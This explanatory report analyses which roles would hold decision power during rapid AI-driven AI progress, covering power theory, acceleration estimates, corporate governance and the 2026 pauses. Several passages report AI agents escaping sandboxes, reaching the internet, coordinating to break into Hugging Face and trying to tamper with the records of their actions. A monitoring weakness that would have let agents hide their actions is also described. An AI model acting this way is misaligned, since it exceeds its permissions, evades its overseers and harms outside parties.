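# Which roles will hold decision-making power during rapid AI progress

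## Which decisions are at issue, and what counts as holding power over them?

An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Computer scientists have speculated about one since the early 1950s, and the frontier companies, which train the most capable AI models, now aim to automate their own research. If they succeed, a few people, or perhaps the AI systems themselves, would make a series of decisions in a short time, some of them hard to reverse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and of the societies that govern it. As chief executive of Anthropic, a frontier company, he is one of those builders.

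Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe the mechanism as a loop. AI systems that can do research enlarge a company's research workforce, which then builds better AI systems that enlarge it further. The loop could run fastest in software, because a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. It is unclear whether the loop would keep accelerating. Each advance may take more effort than the last, experiments use up computing power, some tasks may resist automation, and a large training run can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and in places mixed, though they think it is consistent with an intelligence explosion.

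AI R&D automation is the share of the work of building better AI that AI systems do themselves. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff first wrote code by hand, then copied in snippets from chatbots, then handed whole files to coding agents. According to company figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision was lower, rising from about 1% early in the year to 26% in August. This gap matters because writing the code for an experiment is a smaller task than running the experiment. Anthropic reported both figures about itself.

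Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. This is separate from when AI reaches the human level, since a takeoff could be fast or slow whether it starts soon or late.

Three cases cover most of the range. In the decade case, the important decisions are spread over about ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, ask the reader to imagine the inventions and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 packed into the ten years after 1925. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide on his reply to Khrushchev. Because people and institutions keep their old pace, they suggest that a fairer picture is a century of normal technical change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A decade still leaves time for elections, new laws and court rulings.

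In the one-to-two-year case, the decisions fall within a single term of most elected governments. According to one estimate by Chan and colleagues, which they describe as uncertain, AI progress might take roughly this long to reach ten times its present pace once AI does all the research. In the months case, everything happens within weeks to months, about as long as one large training run takes today. Amodei has recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. In the months case, that wait could take up most of the available time.

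The cases can overlap. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss technology in general, while Chan and colleagues discuss mainly AI itself. The choices about AI systems might fall within a few months at the start of a decade in which medicine and weapons keep changing.

### The decisions

Companies and governments already face most of these decisions, at a slower pace. They have to decide whether to:

1. Start a training run. Anthropic put off the pretraining of its next model, the early stage in which a model learns patterns from data, by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January.
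2. Widen internal deployment, which is the use of a model inside the company that built it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the most advanced systems to go to work there first, and think it likely that a growing number will never leave.
3. Let AI systems run research with less supervision. Anthropic has said that it will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones.
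4. Release a model. OpenAI postponed its GPT-6.1 Astra to gain time to meet its safety criteria, then released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use in mid-November, as reported in Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).
5. Pause. The word covers several different acts. Anthropic held back the general release of new advanced models and delayed pretraining, yet it had gone on updating its Mythos and Fable models in the months before, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.
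6. Share access with a government. Amodei wants mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organisations, and risk assessments that extend to models in use only inside a company.
7. Put AI into military or police use. Chan and colleagues warn that a state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that automating state functions could reduce the number of people whose cooperation a seizure of power requires.
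8. Strike an international agreement on the pace or the uses of AI. Such a deal would need ways of checking compliance, and Chan and colleagues want governments to fund research into them.
9. Fix what the systems may refuse. A developer sets this out in a model specification, a written account of how its AI should behave and whom it should obey. A soldier can refuse an unlawful order; whether an AI system in the same post would refuse it depends largely on this choice.

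Outsiders notice when a model is released, but they have much more trouble noticing the training runs and internal experiments that feed the loop. Exame relayed that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic told the news site Axios in November 2026 that their colleagues were debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the laboratories or stop training more advanced ones. Neither company had announced such a decision for the whole next generation.

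### Five ways to hold power over a decision

The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the definition from which most later work starts. Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), took A to have power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. He expressed the amount of power as a difference between two probabilities:

M = P(B does x, if A acts) − P(B does x, if A does not act)

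Suppose the Senate would raise taxes with probability 0.4 if the president made a televised appeal, and 0.1 otherwise. The president's power over that vote through the appeal is the difference, 0.3. The same measure works well enough for an AI company. A role's power over a training run or a pause is how much the chance of it happening would change if the person in that role acted differently.

A role can change that probability in at least five ways. A company's decision about whether a newly trained model may run its own experiments illustrates all of them. Anthropic's 14-day rule is one answer. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post on the announcement, reports that the rule's waiting period applies to research that would make future models more capable, while safety, security and alignment work (making AI behave as people intend) is exempt.

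Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision or overrule it. In the example, the chief executive has it, subject to a board of directors. Amodei announced the 14-day rule for Anthropic and has said the company may lengthen the wait over time.

Real authority is effective control over a decision, and it often lies with whoever has the information. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished it from formal authority. In their model, a poorly informed superior does best to approve what an informed subordinate proposes. Dahl describes a company president whose announcements are always obeyed at once, but an investigator finds that the head of sales proposed each new policy to him beforehand. With the new model, the researchers who tested it know how it behaves when nobody is watching, and the chief executive knows mainly what they report.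 The exemption in the 14-day rule also gives real authority to whoever judges whether an experiment is safety work or capabilities work, because that person decides much of what the model does in its first two weeks.

A veto is the power to block a decision without the power to make it. Stix and colleagues proposed that each company set up an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board to supervise choices like this one. If the board could refuse permission, it would hold a veto. A government agency would hold one if the law required its approval. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, seems to have a weaker position. Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and an assessment can embarrass a company but can't block a decision by itself. How much power a veto gives depends on what happens when nobody acts. If the model keeps running until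 the company agrees to stop it, the person who can block the stop has the advantage.

Control of the agenda is harder to see. Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, observed that people also exercise power when they sustain the values and rules of procedure that keep certain issues out of the public domain. Where this works best, observers have no decision to study, and those who benefit may not be aware of it. In the example, a manager who records the move to unsupervised experiments as a routine change of settings keeps it from the board, possibly without meaning to. The same thing happens on a larger scale between the company and the state, because a legislature will not debate an experiment it has never heard of. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages on the risks of its models, yet Amodei conceded in September 2026 that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and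 omit", a line that Ball (2026) singled out in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

Outside rules can weaken this control. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic can check its training calendar, but also reports that the company disclosed the pretraining delay in October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. Investors thus learned of the delay a month before Amodei's essay made it news.

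The remaining way to hold power over a decision is to control an input it depends on: computing power, money or skilled labour. A data centre operator can end an experiment by switching off the machines, even with no right to decide on it, and Chan and colleagues want governments to work with such operators to prepare ways to pause particular AI research workloads. Investors have a less direct influence. Anthropic's valuation reached $2 trillion on 19 November 2026, the day it listed its shares, but had dropped to about $1.3 trillion by the end of the month, and Amodei has called the delays costly. Anthropic also depended on its technical staff when it used its delay to move them to security and monitoring, where they helped to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. It could not have done so if they had refused to move or had left. Unlike a veto, control of an input affects every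 decision that uses that input, but it confers power only to the extent that the company cannot get the input elsewhere.

### Why "who is in charge" has no single answer

Dahl argues that saying A has power over B is not very informative unless one also states the base of the power (the resources A can draw on), the means by which A uses them, the amount of power, and its scope, meaning which of B's actions A can affect. Of these, scope most undermines the idea of a single person in charge. Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 United States senators by their influence on Senate votes between 1946 and 1954, separately for foreign policy and for taxes and the economy. Of the eleven in the top group on foreign policy, three were also in the top group on taxes and the economy, and four were in the bottom group. Two of those four, Wiley and Green, had sat for years on the Foreign Relations Committee,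 which suggests that their influence on foreign policy came partly from their committee seats. The ranking is rough because it takes a senator's recorded vote as a sign of what he had done beforehand, so a senator who merely voted with the winners would look influential.

Dahl found a similar pattern in New Haven, Connecticut, where different people were the most influential on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. Bachrach and Baratz objected that he had counted only proposals put forward or vetoed, and so had missed issues that never came up. Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, replies that this was one of six measures in Dahl's book and that the general definition allows for agenda control. If Baldwin is right, the disagreement was mostly about what to count, and a study of power over AI should count both the decisions a role wins and the questions it keeps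 others from raising.

Power is similarly uneven across the nine decisions. The chief executive in the example has formal authority over whether the model runs experiments. She has no vote on an international agreement, though she may hold facts that the negotiators need. She can refuse to supply the police, which gives her control of an input until a rival agrees to sell. A head of government can open talks with another state at short notice but may not know that a training run began last week. A night-shift engineer may decide whether one experiment continues but have no say in whether the model goes on sale.

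MacAskill and Moorhouse name politicians and the chief executives of AI companies as examples of the people with the most power over the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. The five forms of power point to more candidates. Company leaders, meaning chief executives, boards and owners, direct the firms that train the models. Researchers and other staff build and test the systems, and see problems before their superiors do. Heads of government command the state's forces and deal with other states. National security officials advise them and handle much of their information about threats. Legislators can create new powers and duties, and regulators apply existing ones. Independent evaluators, such as METR, test models or inspect companies. AI systems already write most of the code inside the companies that build them. They are the only candidate that Dahl's definition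 excludes, because he confined it to relations among people.

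## How does the speed of progress change which positions matter?

A decision cycle is the time a role needs to notice a problem, decide what to do and have the decision carried out. An engineer's cycle can last an hour, while a legislature's can last several years. This difference does limited harm while AI improves slowly, because when a legislature takes three years to act, the technology is still roughly what it debated. If AI improves fast enough, others will already have decided by the time people in slower roles can act. How much power shifts to faster roles depends on how much AI progress accelerates, and estimates of that differ widely.

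### How large might the acceleration be?

Chan and colleagues base their estimate on the returns to research effort, r, which applies once AI does all the research. It compares the growth of the automated workforce with the growing difficulty of finding improvements. If r is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the growth of the workforce and progress fades. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a constant rate. If r is above 1, the growth of the workforce outweighs the growing difficulty and progress speeds up for as long as r stays above 1, which can't be forever because AI will eventually meet physical limits.

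Their model of software progress is a standard one from the economics of innovation. With A for the quality of the software and L for the amount of research labour, it reads:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × L^λ

Here λ measures how much extra labour adds, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. After full automation, L grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). This growth rate rises over time if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1.

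Historical data from three subfields of AI research give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Across the three, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01. With these averages, each doubling of software quality would make progress about 31% faster, so the next doubling would take 76% as long. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, in line with recent progress in training efficiency. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is today, and a year's worth of progress at the present rate would take about five weeks.

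This number depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Two of the three 90% intervals for r extend well below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38, and at those values there would be almost no acceleration. Halving the difference between λ and β would stretch the 17 months to about 32. The model also breaks down soon after the 17-month mark, because software quality would become infinite after about 19 months if the doublings kept shortening at the same rate. Chan and colleagues accept that real constraints rule this out. They also point to biases in both directions in the estimates of r. The data come from years when computing power grew rapidly, so some gains credited to better ideas may have come from more chips, which would make r too high. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make r too low.

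Chan and colleagues name four frictions, but the calculation includes only one of them, diminishing returns. Limits on computing power may be the most serious omission. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that software alone can't produce an explosion. More efficient algorithms don't help in that case, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training by the same proportion. Nobody knows whether experiments do have to grow like this. The supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028, though AI systems can learn mathematics and coding from their own checked attempts. In theory, hard-to-automate tasks need not stop an explosion if other tasks are automated fast enough. Long training runs might matter less if companies could keep improving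 one model after its initial training, but it is unclear how far that can go.

All of this concerns a future in which AI does all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI already improves AI research enough to sustain an acceleration without more people or chips. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and find that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's engineers have since reported in a survey that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is less than the required 15%, and Cunningham and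 colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their gain.

The 9% is an average over more than a year, and the return on each new point appears to be rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months. Chan and colleagues agree that the gains have not reached the threshold and expect newer systems to approach it. The two papers are therefore compatible, because one describes a loop that is still too weak and the other describes what a strong loop might do. Some of the wider disagreement is over definitions. Two of the economists complain in a note published by METR (2026) that people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean very different things. Their own paper reserves "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in finite time, which is a far stricter test than years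 of progress in months.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, questions the mathematics of that stricter kind of explosion. The equation above treats improvement as continuous, as if every small gain fed back into research at once. In practice a company has to build and train the improved system before it can use it. Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time. Suppose the first generation takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on. Infinitely many generations then fit into four years. But if no generation can take less than, say, a month, only twelve fit into a year, and however much each one adds, the total stays finite. (Ord also uses the letter r, for the exponent 1 + λ − β. Both quantities pass 1 at the same point.)

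Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink towards zero. He finds it plausible that progress would speed up while AI replaced slow human steps, then settle at a much faster but steady exponential rate, and later flatten out. But he points out that even if AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress. That pace would be enough to affect who makes the decisions.

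Another doubt is whether the AI systems would cooperate. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* argues that an AI system has the same reason as humans to avoid building something more capable than itself, since it has no reliable way to make its successor share its goals. The argument applies only to systems that have their own goals and some ability to act on them.

### Decision cycles at ten times today's pace

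The table shows how much progress would happen during each of several processes, measured in time at today's rate and assuming progress is steadily ten times as fast as today. The one-day decision is an assumption, included for comparison.

| Process | Length | Progress in that time, in today's terms | Basis for the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chief executive decides | 1 day | 10 days | Assumption |
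| Anthropic waits before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days | Nearly 5 months | Anthropic's rule |
| The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives notice of an advisory meeting | At least 15 days | At least 5 months | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* |
| A company follows Amodei's recommended wait | 60 to 90 days | About 1.6 to 2.5 years | Amodei's proposal |
| A company completes a large training run | 3 months or more | 2.5 years or more | Chan and colleagues |
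| A member of the US House serves one term | 2 years | 20 years | US Constitution |
| The EU AI Act goes from proposal (April 2021) to enforcement powers over general-purpose models (August 2026) | About 5.3 years | About 53 years | EU legislative timetable |

Government also has many smaller cycles, such as hiring an AI specialist, getting her a security clearance or drafting a rule. AI would make ten months' worth of progress in each month an agency spends on these.

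These conversions are rough. A House term is the time between elections, and members can pass laws at any point during it. Progress would also take time to speed up. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the first 17 months after full automation contain about 40 months of progress at today's rate. If progress then continued at ten times today's rate, a House elected on the day of full automation would see about nine years of progress during its term. That is less than half of the 20 years in the table, but still several generations of technology.

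Training runs are a special case because they are part of the progress that the table measures. If each new generation of AI needs a three-month run, progress can be ten times as fast only if each run delivers two and a half years' worth of improvement, or if most of the improvement happens between runs. A company that finds a way to avoid long runs speeds up everything else, and its executives lose the time they now have to take stock before the next model arrives.

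### Overloaded superiors

Even a chief executive who can decide within a day has to understand what she is deciding. Aghion and Tirole offer a way to put numbers on what happens when she doesn't. In their model the superior learns enough to choose for herself with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. Since a superior who knows too little approves an informed subordinate's proposal, the subordinate effectively decides with probability

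(1 − E) × e

Suppose a chief executive keeps up with seven in ten research decisions, and her head of research keeps up with eight in ten. He effectively makes the decisions that he keeps up with and she doesn't, which is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 of the total. If decisions start to arrive so fast that she keeps up with only two in ten, his share rises to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, even though her formal authority has not changed. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that increase a subordinate's real authority, and an intelligence explosion would bring a lot of both.

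The model assumes that a person either understands a decision or doesn't, and that one person's chance of understanding it doesn't depend on the other's. It also assumes that the two have similar enough goals that a superior who doesn't understand a proposal would rather approve it than do nothing. If the chief executive suspects that her head of research wants to race ahead whatever the risks, she may refuse everything she can't check, and he gains nothing from knowing more.

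The example also holds e fixed, which is a large assumption during an intelligence explosion. If the head of research also falls behind and understands only three decisions in ten, his share drops to 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, where it began. The chance that neither of them understands a decision has then risen from 0.06 to 0.56. In the model, nothing happens in such cases, because choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. In an AI company, however, research that nobody understands may well continue, particularly if AI systems are proposing the next experiment. The formula therefore supports the conclusion that faster progress takes power from overloaded superiors, but that their human subordinates gain it only if they can keep up.

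### Who would see an acceleration first?

Someone has to notice an acceleration before the chief executive can be overloaded with news of it. The earliest signs would appear inside the company, such as experiments that finish sooner or a model that needs less help. Stix and colleagues describe staff and AI systems that can use an unreleased model as having privileged access. Companies have a commercial reason to keep such models to themselves. AI researchers are their scarcest and most valuable workers, and a company that can automate their work may gain more from using the model than from selling it, especially if its customers include its rivals.

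The access itself could be very valuable. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text, each day. AI systems have used about 500,000 tokens while working for up to eight hours on research tasks, which implies the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's. Frontier companies employ only thousands of human researchers, so even on the lowest estimate, whoever controls such a model could direct a workforce hundreds of times larger without outsiders knowing.

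Faster progress makes secrecy more valuable. If outsiders learn of a model three months after the company starts using it, they are three months behind at today's pace, but at ten times that pace they are behind by what would now be two and a half years of progress. A competitor that trails by three months would be just as far behind, which Ord thinks would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Competition would then do less to limit what any one company can do. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that rapid change could temporarily give political elites more power, which they could use to capture institutions. In that case, the effects of a few months' lead could last long after rivals catch up.

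The evidence for the secrecy itself is weaker. Stix and colleagues argued mainly from incentives, and acknowledged that people outside the companies knew little about internal deployment. Since then, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all reported how they use AI in their own research, which a company trying to hide an acceleration would be unlikely to do. But they choose what to report, and mandatory reporting covers little of this work.

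Insiders can also miss things, because privileged access helps only if they are monitoring their AI systems, and those systems may interfere with what they see. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents, each told to complete a cybersecurity test in isolation, coordinated through a makeshift message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

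### When speed helps outsiders

So far, speed seems to favour people who are inside the company and paying attention. But a slow role is weak only if the process continues while the people in that role deliberate, and it can be very strong if the process has to wait for their decision.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that the FDA held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the agency must give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. The paper uses this example to show how fixed schedules hold back urgent work, but it also shows how much power a fixed schedule can give an agency. Even in a pandemic, with every reason to hurry, the manufacturer had to wait for authorisation. An AI regulator whose consent a company needed before internal deployment would be in a similar position to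 the FDA. If progress were ten times faster, a three-month review would hold back two and a half years' worth of progress at today's pace, and the pressure to skip the review would be correspondingly large.

Rules fixed in advance have a similar effect and don't require an official to act quickly. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it applied strictly to every new generation, would set a minimum for Ord's generation time and allow at most 26 generations a year. Amodei's 60 to 90 days would allow four to six. Such a rule also causes a proportionally larger delay as research gets faster. Two weeks would add about a sixth to a generation that takes 90 days, but would make a nine-day generation more than two and a half times as long. Power therefore shifts to whoever wrote the rule before the acceleration began.

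How long it stays there depends on who can change the rule. A company can rewrite its own policy quickly, and Anthropic's policy exempts safety work. A statute is harder to undo because legislatures are slow, which also makes it hard to pass. The long cycles in the table therefore hurt legislators who start late, but they also protect laws that have already passed.

Rules set in advance also have weaknesses. If a rule takes effect when progress reaches a certain speed, someone has to measure that speed, and the best data are inside the company. Ord warns that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions, and that small differences near the threshold lead to very different outcomes. He suggests that companies report their generation times, so that outsiders at least know how often the loop repeats. Chan and colleagues warn that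 if government powers are badly designed, officials could use them to slow every company except a favoured one.

Alarm can bring in powerful outsiders without any such preparation. Cunningham and colleagues note that the Trump administration, which had taken a laissez-faire approach to AI, changed its policy in response to Anthropic's Mythos model. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, alarm raises E, because a president who would normally know nothing of a company's research makes time for it. But a president can give this attention to only a few matters at once. An internal training run that goes smoothly probably won't cause alarm the way a public product or a cyberattack will, even if the training run matters more.

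Progress may not get that fast. If experiments run short of computing power, the pace falls, the figures in the table shrink, and legislatures and courts regain influence. The people who control computing power also become more important, including some outside the AI industry. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Residents and county officials rarely appear in discussions of who will control advanced AI, but they can refuse it land and electricity. However, they can only block data centres that haven't been built yet. If better software is enough to drive the acceleration, a company can run it on the chips it already has, and a planning dispute over its next data centre will come too late to slow it.

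## How much would company leaders, boards and owners decide?

The simplest reason to expect company leaders to hold most of the power in an intelligence explosion is that they decide what their company's existing chips run, unless someone with the right to interfere finds out and acts in time. They divide computing power between research, training and customers. They choose which employees may use an unreleased model and how much of the research it may do. They can widen internal deployment without selling anything, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from them. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider asking companies how they decide to broaden internal deployment, which suggests that governments know little about it now.

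Executives can decide when to start using a new model internally mostly because the law does not clearly address it. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and found that in most of them the word "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. But the chance that a court might one day read the law that way gives a chief executive little reason to wait.

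A company is not one person, though. Its chief executive answers to a board, and someone chooses the board.

### Who can overrule a chief executive?

Anthropic has the most elaborate arrangement, and its stock market listing in November 2026 made much of it public. It is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance investors' interests against a stated public purpose. The prospectus sets out five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale, as Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains the two special shares that matter most. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds one, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the other, which lets it elect and remove a majority of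 the board. The trust is meant to have five independent trustees who know about fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy.

The trust can't dismiss Amodei directly. It can act only through the directors it chooses, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* If those directors supported him, the trustees would have to notice a problem, agree on it, replace some of the directors and wait for the new board to vote. That would be a slow process for trustees who have no part in the company's daily operations.

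Even the right to fill most of a board's seats may not give control of the board. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (October 2026), the pseudonymous writer loops described the company's board shortly before the listing. The trust could fill four of the seven seats, but one of those four was vacant. If the trust's three directors had voted against the other three, Amodei, as chief executive, could have broken the tie. Anthropic may have changed this rule since, because loops expected another revision before the listing. The trustees elect their own successors. The trust's governing agreement was not public, so outsiders could not check how shareholders might dissolve the trust.

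The listing left the founders in a strong position. Their 50.1% lets them fill the seats that the trust does not control, and each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it. If a simple majority settles such questions, four founders could outvote Dario Amodei. Investors paid $81.3 billion for shares, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), but did not gain control of any seat. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Nasdaq's rules do not require Anthropic's committee for nominating directors to be independent, because an independent trust controls the board. Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on the committee.

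The non-profit OpenAI Foundation has a role similar to that of Anthropic's trust. Under the restructuring of October 2025, it appoints the directors of the public benefit corporation that runs OpenAI's business, and can remove them. Its Safety and Security Committee can also halt the release of a model, whereas Anthropic's trust cannot veto a particular decision. But at the time of the restructuring, the foundation and the corporation had almost the same board members, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. Halting a release would also do little about a model the company is already using internally. And formal power to remove a chief executive is not always enough. OpenAI's earlier board dismissed Altman in 2023 and had to take him back within days.

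The other three companies are simpler, and none has a counterpart to Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is part of Alphabet, so its head, Demis Hassabis, answers to Alphabet's chief executive. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, are above them both and together have held just over half of Alphabet's votes. Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive of Meta, chairs its board and has held about three-fifths of its votes. A Meta director who thinks Zuckerberg is moving too fast can argue with him or resign, but the other shareholders cannot outvote him. Elon Musk runs SpaceX, which owns xAI, and has long held a majority of SpaceX's votes.

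All of these bodies also depend on management for information, which limits their real authority. A board will probably learn of a planned share sale well in advance, but it may not learn that a model has begun to design its successor's training data unless someone in management thinks this is worth reporting.

### The pauses of 2026

Several times in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed work that could have made them money. Heath (2026) reported OpenAI's first pause in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, and the second lasted 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). The table lists the main cases.

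| Decision | Timing | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some frontier training (Heath) | Announced 18 August; two weeks, though its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August | An unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it |
| Anthropic halts external cyber evaluations and some training | August | Incidents in which its models attacked real targets during tests |
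| OpenAI pauses training and internal use of its frontier models (The Tribune) | 20 September to 1 October | A research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | Autumn; it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November | GPT-6.1 Astra did not yet meet its safety criteria |
| Anthropic delays pretraining of its next model (The Straits Times) | At least six weeks, from November to January | No incident, according to Amodei |

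OpenAI's September pause in training shows how much of the decision to stop or restart stays inside the company. Before resuming, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted research environments. The agents found unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed what they had found and resumed training on 1 October, after eleven days. It disclosed the restart on 23 October, three weeks after the fact, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

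OpenAI therefore chose when to stop, designed the test for starting again, judged the result and decided when to tell the public. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another outside AI safety organisation, had reviewed part of its defences in a pilot and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. Neither newspaper mentions an order from the foundation or its safety committee. That is only weak evidence that they played no part, because the committee could have persuaded management in private.

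Anthropic's leaders gained discretion in February 2026, when the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. The policy sets out the safeguards Anthropic must add as its models reach certain levels of capability and risk, as summarised in Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Leaders could still choose to pause, and the company halted some training in August and delayed pretraining in November.

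The promise probably did little to bind them anyway, since the company that made it could withdraw it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for California's AI safety law, SB 53, alongside its own policy. He takes this as proof that a company will, if necessary, submit one document to satisfy the law and follow a different one.

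### Can one leader slow down alone?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar motives could take over much of the internet. When others called for a pause in 2023, he had thought it made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

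In September, Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which lets outsiders see what the company is doing without necessarily slowing it down. The limits on pace came in the second step, and some forms of coordination would need the government's support for legal reasons, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products. In Amodei's view, one leader could be more open without the others but needed them to go much slower.

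His main rivals mostly agreed with him. Altman said that OpenAI would adopt the first step too. Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Musk endorsed the call, but Outlook India reported that he thought research was unlikely to slow, while companies could keep new capabilities from the public. If he is right, executives have much more say over what they sell than over how fast their laboratories move. Slowing only releases would then widen the gap between what insiders can use and what everyone else knows about, which would give more power to the people who had agreed to slow down.

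Agreeing on the details was harder. In October, Altman took OpenAI's staff through three proposals the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that the company would soon find out how hard it was to get every frontier developer to accept the same plan. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, they wrote that OpenAI often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and that the September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

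Amodei published his second essay on the same day. The two plans differ mainly in who would enforce them, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI wants the laboratories to agree on thresholds among themselves, measured partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next word of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses some important improvements. OpenAI's plan leaves open where the first limit would be, who would check compliance, and what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. Amodei wants a law that lets public agencies or licensed outsiders block training or deployment.

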